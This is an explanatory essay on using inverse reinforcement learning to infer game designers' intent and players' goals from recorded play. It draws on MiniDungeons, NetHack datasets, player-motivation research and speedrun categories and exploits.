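# Players Who Ignore the Score: Inferring a Game Designer's Intent from Mixed Human Play

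## What is being inferred, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from behaviour. They take recordings of actions, such as a taxi driver's routes or a game player's moves, and search for a reward function under which those actions would have been sensible. Games seem well suited to IRL because the software can log every move, many people play, and each game has a designer who wanted players to do or feel something. But people often want different things from the same game, while standard IRL methods assume that everyone in the recordings wanted the same thing.

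MiniDungeons, a small turn-based game that researchers built to study how people make decisions, illustrates the problem. *Procedural Personas as Critics for Dungeon Generation* (Liapis, Holmgård and colleagues) describes a level as a grid of 12 by 12 tiles with an entrance, an exit, eight monsters, seven treasures and four potions. The hero starts with 40 hit points, loses between 5 and 14 in each fight, and gets 10 back from a potion. Stepping on a treasure adds to a counter on the screen and has no other effect on the game. Stepping on the exit ends the level. A player who walks past all seven treasures and goes straight to the exit finishes with a counter of zero, but may not have done badly, because they may only have been trying to reach the exit.

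### Score, intent and intention

That conclusion runs together three things that need separate names.

The *score* is the number a game computes and shows, and it is the designer's written proxy for good play. In MiniDungeons it is a limited proxy because it counts only treasure. A player who makes a quick, clean exit and one who dies in the first corridor both score zero if they collect none.

The *designer's intent* is what the designer wanted players to do or experience, which the score and the rules only partly reflect. MiniDungeons is a useful case because its makers wrote down their intent more explicitly than most do. They gave the levels many branching points, guarded some treasures with monsters and left others unguarded, and usually included an easy path to the exit with little fighting. According to Liapis and colleagues, these patterns were meant to let players show different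 styles of decision-making. Running for the exit is therefore one of the styles the levels were designed to allow, and anyone who took the score as a full statement of intent would misread the game.

The player's *intention* is the goal the player acts on. The straight run fits a player who wants a fast time, is afraid of the monsters, or is bored and wants the level over with. In *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making*, Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues (2016) start from the position in decision theory that people's values are idiosyncratic, so a researcher can in principle assume nothing definite about them beforehand. They reasonably relax this for games, because rules and counters suggest to players which outcomes are worth having.

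The suggestion seems to work on most people, but not all. Thirty-eight people played all ten MiniDungeons levels. A few took every treasure in every level, others rushed to the exit, and others misjudged a fight and died. The researchers compared recordings of their play with five procedural personas, artificial players that each have one fixed goal. The treasure-collecting persona best matched 86% of the recordings, and the monster-killing one best matched 8%. These figures are uncertain evidence of what the players wanted, because the treasure collector also got a smaller bonus for reaching the exit, and the best match among five candidates may not be the player's real goal.

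### The vocabulary of reward

IRL takes its terms from reinforcement learning. The definitions here follow *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), applied to the dungeon.

A *state* is the situation at one moment, described fully enough to predict what can happen next. Here that includes where the hero stands, how many hit points remain, and which monsters, potions and treasures are left. An *action* is a choice open to the player in that state, here a step in one of four directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that results when somebody plays. A recorded trajectory that a method learns from is usually called a *demonstration*, although the player may not have meant to demonstrate anything.

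A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and the theory assumes that the player tries to make the total large. The total usually carries a discount. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the *discounted return* is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, delay makes no difference. With γ at 0.9, a treasure worth one point counts for only about 0.35 if it lies ten steps away, so an impatient player may skip a distant treasure that a patient player with the same rewards would fetch.

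A player's intention may be a reward function very different from the score. *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics* (Holmgård, Green and colleagues, 2018) defines several such functions for MiniDungeons 2, a more complex successor to MiniDungeons in which reaching the exit wins the level and treasure counts towards a separate score. The Runner persona is rewarded for being close to the exit and loses 0.01 for every step. The Treasure Collector gets 0.7 times the share of the level's treasure it has opened, plus 0.3 times its closeness to the exit. Both lose 5 if the hero dies. The researchers used an evolutionary search to fit each persona's planning method to its formula, then ran each persona 50 times on each of 11 maps. The Runner reached the exit every time and opened 10% of the treasure on average. The Treasure Collector opened 35% but reached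 the exit in only 54% of its runs, often because it ran out of time. Which persona is the better player therefore depends on whether they are judged by wins or by treasure.

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function. A program tries actions, observes the rewards that follow, and adjusts its policy until the expected return is high. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The answer is never unique, because infinitely many reward functions could explain what the expert did, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

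### Why work backwards from play?

Writing a reward function by hand can be difficult. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a good driver trades off many things at once, and that it may be difficult to write down exactly how to weigh them against each other. Gleave and Toyer point out that even getting a robot to insert a peg using camera images takes a non-trivial reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, conclude more generally from earlier work that a reward somebody has written down is only one source of information about the reward they intended. We can think of a game's score in the same way. We can learn something about what the makers of MiniDungeons cared about from the treasure counter, and we might learn more from what people do in the levels.

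Play is also easy to collect. The 38 users of MiniDungeons played online and produced 380 recordings, and a commercial game can log far more without asking players to do anything extra. Gleave and Toyer make the same point about carmakers, which can learn from their customers' driving.

None of this guarantees that play reveals intent, and early tests of IRL on video games did not examine whether it does. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) trained an artificial expert on the game's own score, inferred a reward from eight of its demonstrations, and trained a new player on that reward. In Catcher, where a paddle catches falling blocks, the new player came close to the expert. In the racing game Enduro, it scored some points but stayed far below the expert's 400 or more. The score was both the expert's goal, by construction, and the measure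 of success. Such a test can show whether a method recovers a known goal, but human players' goals are unknown, and there is no reason to expect them to match the score.

### A model of imperfect choice

If IRL assumed perfect play, one wasted step would be enough to rule out the hypothesis that a player wanted the fastest exit. People waste steps all the time, so the standard methods assume that players choose better runs more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea its usual form. With the extra parameter β (beta) that Jeon and colleagues include, the probability of a trajectory τ is

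P(τ) = exp(β × R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(β × R) over all the trajectories the player could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two runs with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a run's probability by the same factor.

β says how reliably the player picks the more rewarding option. At zero the reward has no influence and every run is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity only the very best runs keep any probability.

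A small calculation shows how much depends on it. In an imaginary level, the player has only two options, which are to walk straight to the exit in 12 steps or to collect all the treasure and reach the exit in 40. Both runs end at the exit with the hero alive, so the terms for reaching the exit and surviving cancel in the MiniDungeons 2 formulas. The straight run scores 0.28 higher under the Runner's formula (28 steps saved, at 0.01 each), and the long run scores 0.7 higher under the Treasure Collector's. Suppose an observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely and then sees the straight run.

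| β | Chance that a Runner goes straight | Chance that a Treasure Collector goes straight | Odds on Runner after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 57% | 33% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.1% | about 1,000 to 1 |

The same recording provides almost no evidence at β = 1 and is close to conclusive at β = 10, but nobody observes β directly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods, which infer a probability for each candidate reward, still need the researcher to choose β, and that a wrong choice can bias the result. The value of β is also meaningful only relative to the units of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

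Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to justify an exponential over other curves that rise with reward. Each run is described by a few counts, such as steps taken and treasures opened, and the reward is a weighted sum of those counts. Many probability distributions over runs would reproduce the average counts in the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most spread-out one, because it adds no preference the averages don't require, and that distribution is the exponential one. Fitting it is fairly simple in outline. If the recorded players opened three treasures on average and the model's players open five, the algorithm lowers the weight on treasure, and it keeps adjusting until the averages agree.

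The unmodified formula applies only to games with no randomness of their own, such as MiniDungeons 2. In the original MiniDungeons, the damage from each fight is random, so the unmodified formula biases the model towards risky actions. Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant, maximum *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the player's choices, given what the player knows at each step.

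Other methods apply the exponential to single actions instead of whole runs, replacing R(τ) with the expected return from each action. The two versions can disagree. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The whole-run model gives each route a third of the probability. The action model splits the probability at the first fork, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. They count this against the action model, and for their purposes they are probably right. But games have many redundant moves. If the two overlapping routes differ only in which side of a pillar the hero passes, the whole-run model gives two-thirds of the probability to what any player would call one choice. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces the difficulty to an assumption behind the exponential rule,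 that the relative preference between two actions doesn't depend on what else is available. He derives the rule from this and a few other assumptions, and says that the assumption fails when actions are similar or redundant.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that β is usually read as treating every departure from the best choice as uniform random noise. But a player who wants treasure and has never noticed that monsters can be beaten will make the same mistake repeatedly, and the model has no separate way to represent that.

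### One reward for everyone

All of this concerns a single player's reward. With many recordings, the standard method multiplies their probabilities together and looks for the reward function that makes the product largest. Using the same reward function in every factor is the *single-reward assumption*, which is easy to miss because it requires no extra algebra.

Ziebart and colleagues explicitly treated 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers as sharing one reward function. They used GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks to learn the drivers' "collective utility function". Each trip could have its own destination, but the weights on 22 features of the road, such as speed, number of lanes and left turns, were the same for every driver and every trip. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched the real one for 79% of the distance, compared with 72%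 for a model that picked the fastest route. A pooled reward can therefore be useful for prediction. However, the comparison didn't include a model with separate weights for each driver, so it doesn't show how much pooling reduced accuracy.

The assumption persisted long after that experiment. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) finds it throughout the main line of IRL research, from early linear rewards to later neural-network methods, and says that it often fails because datasets mix behaviour from several sources. Multi-intention IRL instead assumes that several unlabelled goals produced the data and tries to recover a reward for each.

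The assumption of a shared goal is at least plausible for taxi drivers, who do the same job in the same city and lose money by dawdling. The MiniDungeons players were anonymous users with no such common purpose. Fitting one reward to their 380 recordings treats the player who took every treasure and the player who ran for the exit as if both were trying, imperfectly, to do the same thing.

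## What do players pursue when they ignore the score?

MiniDungeons has only a few goals for players to pursue. NetHack, a much larger dungeon game, has hundreds, and its players hold tournaments for feats that have little to do with points. To win, a player has to find the Amulet of Yendor deep in a dungeon that changes with every game, carry it out and offer it to a god, which players call ascending. The game also keeps a score, which rises with gold, gems and much else. Even the game's own manual page, in the version that comes with Arch Linux, separates winning from "merely playing to beat other people's high scores".

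NetHack matters for inverse reinforcement learning because a public server has recorded its players for years. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced a version of the game for AI research, suggests using the server's archive of more than five million human games for this purpose. Researchers who do so have to work out what the players were trying to do.

### Challenges, collections and deliberate deaths

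Some NetHack players make the game harder on purpose by following voluntary restrictions called conducts, which have a chapter in the official manual. A vegetarian eats no meat, a pacifist kills nothing, an illiterate character neither reads nor writes, and an atheist never prays. The program tracks each conduct and lists the unbroken ones at the end, which gives the player "bragging rights". According to the manual, few people attempt conducts on their first win. Keeping one can be dangerous, since prayer may save a starving character. A model that assumes every player wants to survive would treat an atheist's deliberate choice to starve without praying as a mistake.

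Tournament prizes show the range of goals players pursue, and two equally skilled experts may aim for opposite scores. NetHackWiki's *The November NetHack Tournament* lists 17 leaderboards for the 2026 event, including one for the highest-scoring game and one for the lowest-scoring ascension, so some entrants try to win with as few points as they can. Junethack, a summer tournament, has the same two prizes, and its *Trophies and competitions* specifies that negative scores don't count towards the low one.

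There are also prizes for speed, and many for completionists, the players who try to finish or collect everything. The November tournament has 395 achievements, and one of its trophies requires a win with every permitted combination of role, race, alignment and gender. In 2025 the 281 entrants won only 330 of the 13,823 games they played.

Another leaderboard counts unique deaths. The host, Hardfought, invites people on its page *The November Nethack Tournament* (2023) to "see how many different ways you can get yourself killed". One drowning in a recording looks like a mistake, and an observer would probably need to see the same player die in a dozen unrelated ways before suspecting that the player was collecting deaths.

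The conduct list mostly doesn't show what each player wanted. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) turned part of the server's archive into the NetHack Learning Dataset, with about 1.5 million games that some 48,000 people played between 2009 and 2020. It added more than 100,000 games by a hand-written bot that had won a 2021 contest judged mainly on median score. For both the human and the bot games, the paper counted how many ended with each conduct unbroken.

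| Conduct | Human games | Bot games |
|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 52.1% | 2.4% |
| Illiterate | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| Foodless (ate nothing at all) | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Pacifist | 8.5% | 0.3% |

An unbroken conduct in NetHack is weak evidence that the player was trying to keep it. Half of all players kept the atheist conduct, but most of them probably died or gave up before they had any reason to pray. Every conduct counts as intact when a game begins, as NetHackWiki explains, and the median human game lasted 3,766 turns, compared with 20,414 for the bot. The illiterate conduct is even stronger evidence of the problem, because the bot kept it about as often as people did, although its developers were competing on score and had no evident reason to avoid reading.

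Two kinds of game are better evidence of a player's intent. One is a win, because it is hard to carry the Amulet out without ever eating meat unless you mean to. The dataset has about 22,000 wins, or 1.46% of the games. The other is a game with a conduct that the player must declare beforehand. To get credit for never wearing armour, a player has to set an option called "nudist" before starting. That conduct is intact in 0.04% of the human games, so the file itself records what the player was attempting in roughly 600 of the 1.5 million games.

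### Four types from an argument, ten motives from a survey

NetHack is mostly a solitary game. In shared online worlds players can also want things from one another, and the best-known classification of players comes from one of those. Richard Bartle's *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades* grew out of a long argument on a British MUD, a text-based world that many people play in at once. From November 1989 to May 1990 its most experienced players debated what people want from such a game. About 15 of them took a major part, perhaps 15 more joined in now and then, and together they wrote several hundred posts. Bartle, the senior administrator, summarised the result as four types:

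- Achievers want points, treasure and higher levels.
- Explorers want to find out how the world works. Bartle's sample explorer has noticed that uranium causes radiation sickness even inside a bag, unless you drop the bag, wait 20 seconds and pick it up again, and would like to know why.
- Socialisers want company and conversation, and the game is a backdrop.
- Killers want to impose themselves on other people, usually by attacking them, and enjoy the distress.

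Richard Bartle arranged his four player types on two axes. One runs from an interest in the world to an interest in other players, and the other from acting *on* things to interacting *with* them. Achievers act on the world and explorers interact with it, while killers act on other players and socialisers interact with them.

Only achievers want what the score measures for its own sake, but all four types collect points. Killers need levels before they can do much damage. Socialisers may need them to unlock spells for communicating, and explorers may need them to reach the next part of the world. A log showing an hour of treasure-hunting could therefore come from a player of any type. Bartle thought it was very difficult to classify people from transcripts of their play outside narrow domains, and suggested giving them a short anonymous questionnaire instead.

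He also thought that a good MUD should serve more than one type of player. Too many killers drive away the achievers they prey on, and achievers get bored when there are too few explorers, so administrators have to choose the mixture they want and adjust the game to keep it. A designer who wants several kinds of player to coexist has a goal that no single player's reward function would express.

Bartle's evidence was the opinions of about thirty veterans of one game. Yee (2005), in *Motivations of Play in MMORPGs*, went to the players of much bigger online role-playing games, including EverQuest and Ultima Online. About 3,000 of them answered 40 questions on a five-point scale, such as how important it was to level up fast, or how often they made up stories for their characters. Yee then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall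 together. Ten groups emerged, accounting for 60% of the variation in the answers, and they fell into three families:

| Family | Motives |
|---|---|
| Achievement | Advancement, mechanics, competition |
| Social | Socialising, relationships, teamwork |
| Immersion | Discovery, role-playing, customisation, escapism |

Yee differs most clearly from Bartle on role play. Bartle had linked it with socialising, but Yee found the two largely unrelated. One 28-year-old man told Yee that he liked being someone else for a couple of hours, which a player can do without talking to anyone.

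Bartle's explorer type also combined two largely separate interests, discovering places and working out the rules. In *A Model of Player Motivations*, Yee recalls that he could not find this type in his data until he looked for the two interests separately. Killers and achievers were more closely related than Bartle supposed. Players who enjoyed annoying others also tended to enjoy competition, and both interests were moderately correlated with wanting to advance (about 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

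Yee and Bartle disagree most over whether types exist at all. Yee argues that if a dominant motive suppressed the others, people who scored high on achievement would score low on the social questions, but the correlations among the three families were below 0.1. Bartle could reply that he wrote that most players leaned at least a little towards all four styles. Yee answers that Bartle's account of how the types affect one another's numbers makes sense only if most players belong mainly to one type.

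Yee seems to be right about people's general tastes. How much someone cares about levelling up barely predicts how much they care about friends. But he asked about habits and preferences over months of play, so his results can't show whether one motive takes over on a particular evening. The respondents were also volunteers who found the survey through websites for players of these games, and, as Yee acknowledges, a factor analysis can find only motives that the questions ask about.

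The questions a study asks strongly affect which types of player it finds. Yee (2002) warned in *Bartle's Types* that a test which forces people to choose between achiever and explorer will produce a division whether or not one exists. In *Unveiling Gamer Archetypes through Multi modal feature Correlations and Unsupervised Learning*, Kanwal, Siddiqui and Ali (2025) ran a clustering algorithm on survey answers from 113 gamers and also got four types, but different ones, including "Disciplined Optimizers" and "Immersive Social Story-Seekers". The sample is small and the clusters overlap a good deal, but it would still be rash to expect an algorithm to discover a definitive set of four player types.

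The dispute affects what an IRL method should look for. If Bartle is right, the recordings come from a few distinct types of player, and it makes sense to sort them by type. If Yee is right, each player weights a common list of motives differently, and sorting players into groups means dividing a continuum at more or less arbitrary points. Both could be partly right, because a person with mixed tastes may still pursue one goal at a time.

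### Rules, goals and the wish to win

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits considered whether someone with these other aims is playing the game at all. He described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A player, in his sense, accepts both the rules and the goal. He distinguished players from triflers, who follow the rules but don't pursue the goal, cheats, who pursue the goal but break the rules, and spoilsports, who care about neither.

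The NetHack player who collects deaths is a trifler. The vegetarian who tries to win is a full player who takes on one more unnecessary obstacle than the game requires. The person aiming for the lowest-scoring win is harder to classify, being an unusually skilful player if the goal of NetHack is to ascend but a trifler if the goal is to score. Suits's categories can't be applied until somebody specifies the goal, which is in dispute for a game with both a score and a win condition. His categories also don't match Bartle's exactly. Bartle's killers may look like spoilsports to their victims, but they break no rules in a MUD that allows player-killing.

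C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher, divides players by why they try to win, a distinction Henderson summarises in *The games we want to be playing*. An achievement player wants the result above all and sees little point in playing without a good chance of winning. A striving player tries to win because they enjoy the struggle.

IRL may be unable to tell achievement players from striving players, because the two may make exactly the same moves. Both try to win during the game, and a method given only their moves will correctly infer that goal for both. They differ in how they choose what to play. If offered a much easier dungeon, the achievement player should take it, while the striving player may well refuse. A recording that begins on the first turn contains none of those choices, with the small exception of a declared conduct.

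Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) describes a change in the other direction, which he calls value capture. In Henderson's account, a person starts with rich and subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified and often numerical version of them, and ends up pursuing that version. In Audible's interview *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, Nguyen says he worries that people stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them. He doesn't object to scores as such. If value capture happens in video games, displaying the score causes some of the score-chasing in a dataset, and the same people might have played differently with the score hidden.

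### Goals that people make up

Most of the NetHack goals have a name and a prize, but people also invent goals that nobody has listed. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of his grocery store's car park. To study such inventions, they put people in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to propose a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small programming language, so that every goal became a program that computes a score from a stretch of behaviour.

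The games had a lot in common. The five most frequent building blocks made up 47.5% of all those used. People mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. But half of the 126 distinct building blocks appeared only once, so even a long list of goals written beforehand would have missed much of what people came up with.

The researchers then trained a model to generate new games in the same language, and 100 other people rated human and generated games without knowing which was which. In 892 ratings, generated games that resembled human ones in their general make-up scored about as well as the human games on all seven measures, including fun and creativity. Generated games whose general make-up matched no human game seemed less human-like and were harder to understand than the human games. This suggests the programs capture some of what makes a goal seem natural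 to people. The experiment can't show how often players replace a game's existing score with goals like these, because it asked people to invent games and didn't give them a score.

Many of the invented goals pose a technical difficulty because they depend on what has already happened, such as throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without having stepped off the rug. NetHack's conducts also depend on history. Two heroes may stand on the same square with the same belongings and the same health, but if one of them ate a meat ration a thousand turns ago, only the other can still achieve a vegetarian win. A reward function that depends only on the present situation treats the two heroes identically unless the description of the situation includes that piece of history. Without it, an IRL method can't recover the vegetarian's goal from any number of recordings.

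### What the recordings leave out

The NetHack Learning Dataset has screens and times for each human game, and a summary of how it ended that includes the final score, the cause of death and the conducts. It has no keypresses or running record of rewards, so a method that needs actions must first guess them from successive screens. The files also omit anything the player was reading during the game, which matters because people often learn NetHack from a wiki. Hambro and colleagues write that humans may be playing for fun or discovery, and that some try to win with as low a score as possible.

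Hambro and colleagues still relied on an idea of what players ought to want when they cleaned the data. They removed games that ended within ten turns because the player quit or escaped, since people often restart until they get a good starting character. They also removed one game with a negative number of turns. The player had survived so long that the turn counter, which can go a little past two billion, overflowed. They thought it unlikely that this game showed a drive to ascend, and worried that it would bias the dataset. Removing it is sensible if the purpose is to train a bot to win, but a study of what players want would lose one of the most obvious cases of an unusual goal in the archive.

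The score has a bigger role in an earlier collection, *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017). The researchers set up a website where visitors could play five Atari games, including Space Invaders and Montezuma's Revenge. The dataset contains the screen, action, reward and current score at every step of 2,367 games played, about 45 hours in all. The researchers ranked these by final score and called the bottom half "novice" and the top 5% "expert".

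They then trained an artificial player to imitate different portions of the data. In all five games, the player trained on the top 5% scored higher than the one trained on everything. In the arcade game Q\*bert, it scored 545 points against 146. The gain was modest in some games, and in Space Invaders and Video Pinball, pressing buttons at random scored higher than either player. The experiment also measures success by score, so it indicates that high-scoring games are better material for learning to score, but not what the low scorers were doing.

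Many of the visitors probably wanted a high score. These arcade games offer little else to pursue, and the site displayed two progress bars, one comparing the visitor with the best human result and one with an AI system. The dataset rests on the assumption that visitors had this ambition, but the researchers added the bars to keep people engaged, so the bars may have created some of it. Games lasted a little over a minute on average, and the site saved a game whenever somebody closed the tab, so a low score may come from a weak player or from someone who looked around and left.

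Kurin and colleagues also deleted every game with a final score of zero, reasoning that the visitor had only opened and closed the application. That is doubtful for Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so hard to earn that their random player averaged zero over 100 games. They also don't report asking visitors what they were trying to do. A visitor who spent a minute jumping around the first room to see what would happen would therefore have been deleted if they scored nothing, and would otherwise appear in the data as a novice.

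## What do speedruns and exploits show about a designer's intent?

Unlike the visitors to the Atari website, speedrunners state their goal. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or part of one, as fast as possible under a community's stated rules. To get a place on a leaderboard, a player must enter a category, which defines what the run must achieve and what the player may not do.

### Goals with rules attached

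Some speedrun categories exist for many games. Any percent, written any%, requires only that the player reach the end. 100% requires completing everything in the game, so it is a timed version of a completionist's goal. Low% requires finishing while completing or collecting as little as possible, and glitchless forbids using bugs. Communities add other categories to suit the game. Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) has 32 levels and hidden "warp zones" that let Mario skip many of them, so its players also keep a warpless category. A separate leaderboard has 40 more categories, including one for finishing the game with one hand.

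| *Super Mario Bros.* category | Restrictions | Human record |
|---|---|---|
| Any% | Glitches and warp zones both allowed | 4:54.299 |
| Glitchless | No wall jumps, wrong warps or other listed glitches | 5:02.685 |
| Warpless | No warp zones, so the player crosses all 32 levels | 18:49.972 |

The rules also set the timing, which starts when the player gains control of Mario and ends just after he touches the axe behind Bowser, the last enemy. Volunteer moderators check each submission and vote on changes to the rules.

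With that much written down, a category is very nearly a reward function. For a run τ that lasts T(τ) frames (a frame is one update of the screen, about a sixtieth of a second),

R(τ) = −T(τ) if the run meets the category's conditions, and −∞ otherwise.

Every frame costs one point, and a disqualified run is worth less than the slowest valid one.

One American player, Niftski, holds all three records in the table. An observer who assumed he was always playing any% would conclude that he wasted about 500 frames in his glitchless record and nearly 14 minutes in his warpless one. The category labels explain the extra time. A player's goal can change from run to run, which is a problem for any method that gives each player a single reward function.

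### Reading a run when the goal is known

Even a labeled speedrun needs interpretation. *Super Mario Bros.* moves on to the next level only when an internal counter completes a cycle of 21 frames, about 0.35 seconds, so a runner who finishes a level mid-cycle has to wait. A runner who stumbles and loses ten frames may therefore start the next level no later than one who didn't. An IRL method that accounts for the counter will rate the two runs equally, while one that measures how quickly Mario crosses the level will count the stumble as a mistake.

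A bigger difficulty is that the leaderboard keeps only a player's best time. Top runners may make thousands of attempts and abandon most of them early. A trick might save 0.35 seconds when it works, but fail 19 times in 20 and lose 20 seconds with each failure. Trying it would make the average run about 19 seconds slower, but a runner who restarts after every failure loses only practice time and will eventually get the faster record. Standard IRL assumes that players maximise their *expected* return, so it would infer that this runner either enjoys the trick for its own sake or has badly misjudged it. At a charity marathon, where the same runner gets one attempt in front of an audience, they have good reason to leave the trick out. A complete log of an evening of record attempts would also contain dozens of games that stop after a minute, much like those of the Atari visitors who closed the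 tab.

Speedruns have one great advantage as data: perfect play can be estimated independently. In a tool-assisted speedrun, the player uses an emulator to advance the game one frame at a time, returning to saved points until every input is right, and produces a list of button presses that anyone can replay. The fastest such run that keeps to the rules for human players takes 4:54.265. Niftski set his any% record during a livestream on 31 October 2026, and Velasco (2026), in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*, puts it two frames from perfection, a gap of about 0.01%. In the imperfect-choice model, the runner's β must therefore be very high, at least in the attempts that survive.

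An even faster tool-assisted run, from 2011, takes 4:54.032. It involves pressing left and right at the same time, which an unmodified controller can't do and the rules forbid in human runs. So the best possible time also depends on the category.

"Perfect" here means the best anyone has found. Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPEEDRUNBENCH* that proving a run optimal would require either showing that a certain number of frames is unavoidable or searching everything the game can do, which is impractical for a game of this size.

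Speedruns let us infer the runner's goal far more precisely than Nintendo's. An any% run crosses only 8 of the 32 levels, so a reward fitted to any% records would place no value on three-quarters of the levels the designers built. But we can't conclude that skipping levels went against the designers' wishes, because they put the warp zones in the game. Runners combine those with a "wrong warp", a glitch that sends Mario somewhere other than the pipe's intended destination. In a recording, both look like Mario entering a pipe and coming out somewhere useful.

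The glitchless category comes closest to a statement about the designers, because its list of banned techniques is in effect the community's theory of what the designers did not intend. That theory may well be good, but it comes from people who have studied the game closely rather than from the moves in their recordings.

### Two ways to skip a level

Sequence breaking means breaking a game's intended order by skipping a part that players normally have to complete. Two versions of *Prince of Persia* show how differently it can work. The player has to guide the Prince through a series of levels and rescue a princess within a time limit, originally an hour. Challenger (2026) describes a trick for each version in *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383*.

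In the version for the PC Engine console, the player moves the Prince to a closed exit door, opens the pause menu and selects "Game End". While the screen fades out over a few seconds, the game stops treating the door as solid, so the Prince can walk through it into the next level. Exits are often close to where the Prince starts, so this trick lets a player skip about 60% of the game.

The version for the Super Nintendo (SNES) also misbehaves when a player quits, but there the quit command corrupts the game's memory:

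1. The player selects "Game End" on the last frame before the Prince crosses into another room.
2. The game runs one more frame before it quits, and spends that frame loading and drawing the new room while it is already dismantling the level.
3. Pieces of loose rubble now use out-of-date memory addresses, and they appear as a cloud of garbage somewhere on the screen.
4. If the Prince is touching the cloud during that frame, the game writes a value to a place in memory where it doesn't belong. This may change the number of the current level, the Prince's health, or the settings that turn on cheats.

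Challenger skips 15 of the game's 20 levels within the first minute by choosing the room and the position. The submission took 62,095 re-recordings. It includes a deliberate death on level 17, which prevents the game from getting stuck when level 20 begins.

An ordinary observer would misread most of this. Choosing "Game End" is normally the best evidence in a log that a player wants to stop playing, but here it is the fastest way forward. The death looks like a mistake but saves time. Challenger explains both in the notes by naming the goal ("warp glitch") and stating that the run minimises time on the game's clock rather than real time.

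Using glitches doesn't prove that a player wants to go fast, either. One author on TASVideos, the site that hosts these runs, submitted nearly two and a half hours of glitches and senseless deaths under the label "glitchfest", stating that the aim was to show as many glitches as possible. A single glitch isn't enough for a method to infer whether the player wanted to save time or show off the glitch.

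### What the code permits

An exploit proves that the program allows some sequence of inputs to lead to a certain situation, whether or not anybody planned it. The people who programmed the PC Engine door presumably wanted it to stop the Prince, but their code lets him through while the game is quitting.

The programmers may not have known that the exception existed, as in an extreme example from *Super Mario Bros.* in 2026. On 13 March a casual player posted clips of *The Lost Levels*, the game's Japanese sequel, including one of it crashing in the final level. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that the crash was a complete accident. Crashes interest speedrunners because they may point to an error that a player can control, according to Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), which relays a report by the games site Polygon. Polygon's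 headline in April called the result the biggest glitch in the game's 40-year history.

A glitch in the original *Super Mario Bros.* allows *arbitrary code execution*, which means that a player can enter instructions through the game and make the console run them. It works only under demanding conditions that depend on the hardware, according to Smith (2026) in *Super Mario Bros just got its “holy grail” glitch*. Kotaku judged that it was not yet a game-changing tool for speedruns.

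This discovery is also a problem for IRL. The probability of a run in the maximum-entropy model depends on Z, a sum over all the runs the player could have made. For forty years, that sum should have included runs that nobody knew were possible. If someone found a practical way to use the glitch to jump to the ending, every earlier any% record would look very poor under the any% reward, even though the runners were pursuing exactly that reward. The sensible fix is to count only the options a player knew about, but a recording rarely shows what those were. Nor can anyone infer from the glitch's absence over those forty years that players or Nintendo disapproved of it.

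### Patching, tolerating and designing for exploits

We can learn more about intent from how developers react to exploits than from the exploits themselves. Fujinuma and colleagues mention developers who patched their games in response to speedrun records, others who deliberately preserved exploits, and several studios that let speedruns shape their design decisions.

A patch is some evidence that a developer did not want what it removes, but the exact change matters. When Nintendo remade *Super Mario Bros.* for the *Super Mario All-Stars* collection, it corrected some glitches. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches* describes an underwater pipe in the original containing an enemy plant that was invisible but could still hurt Mario and be hit by his fireballs. The remake made the plant visible, so the designers probably always meant players to see it. The remake also capped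 lives at 128. This limits what players gain from a repeatable trick for collecting lives, but it doesn't show that Nintendo objected to the trick itself.

The absence of a patch is much harder to interpret. In 1985, Nintendo could not update cartridges it had already sold. Even today, a developer may leave a bug alone because few people use it or because fixing it might break something else.

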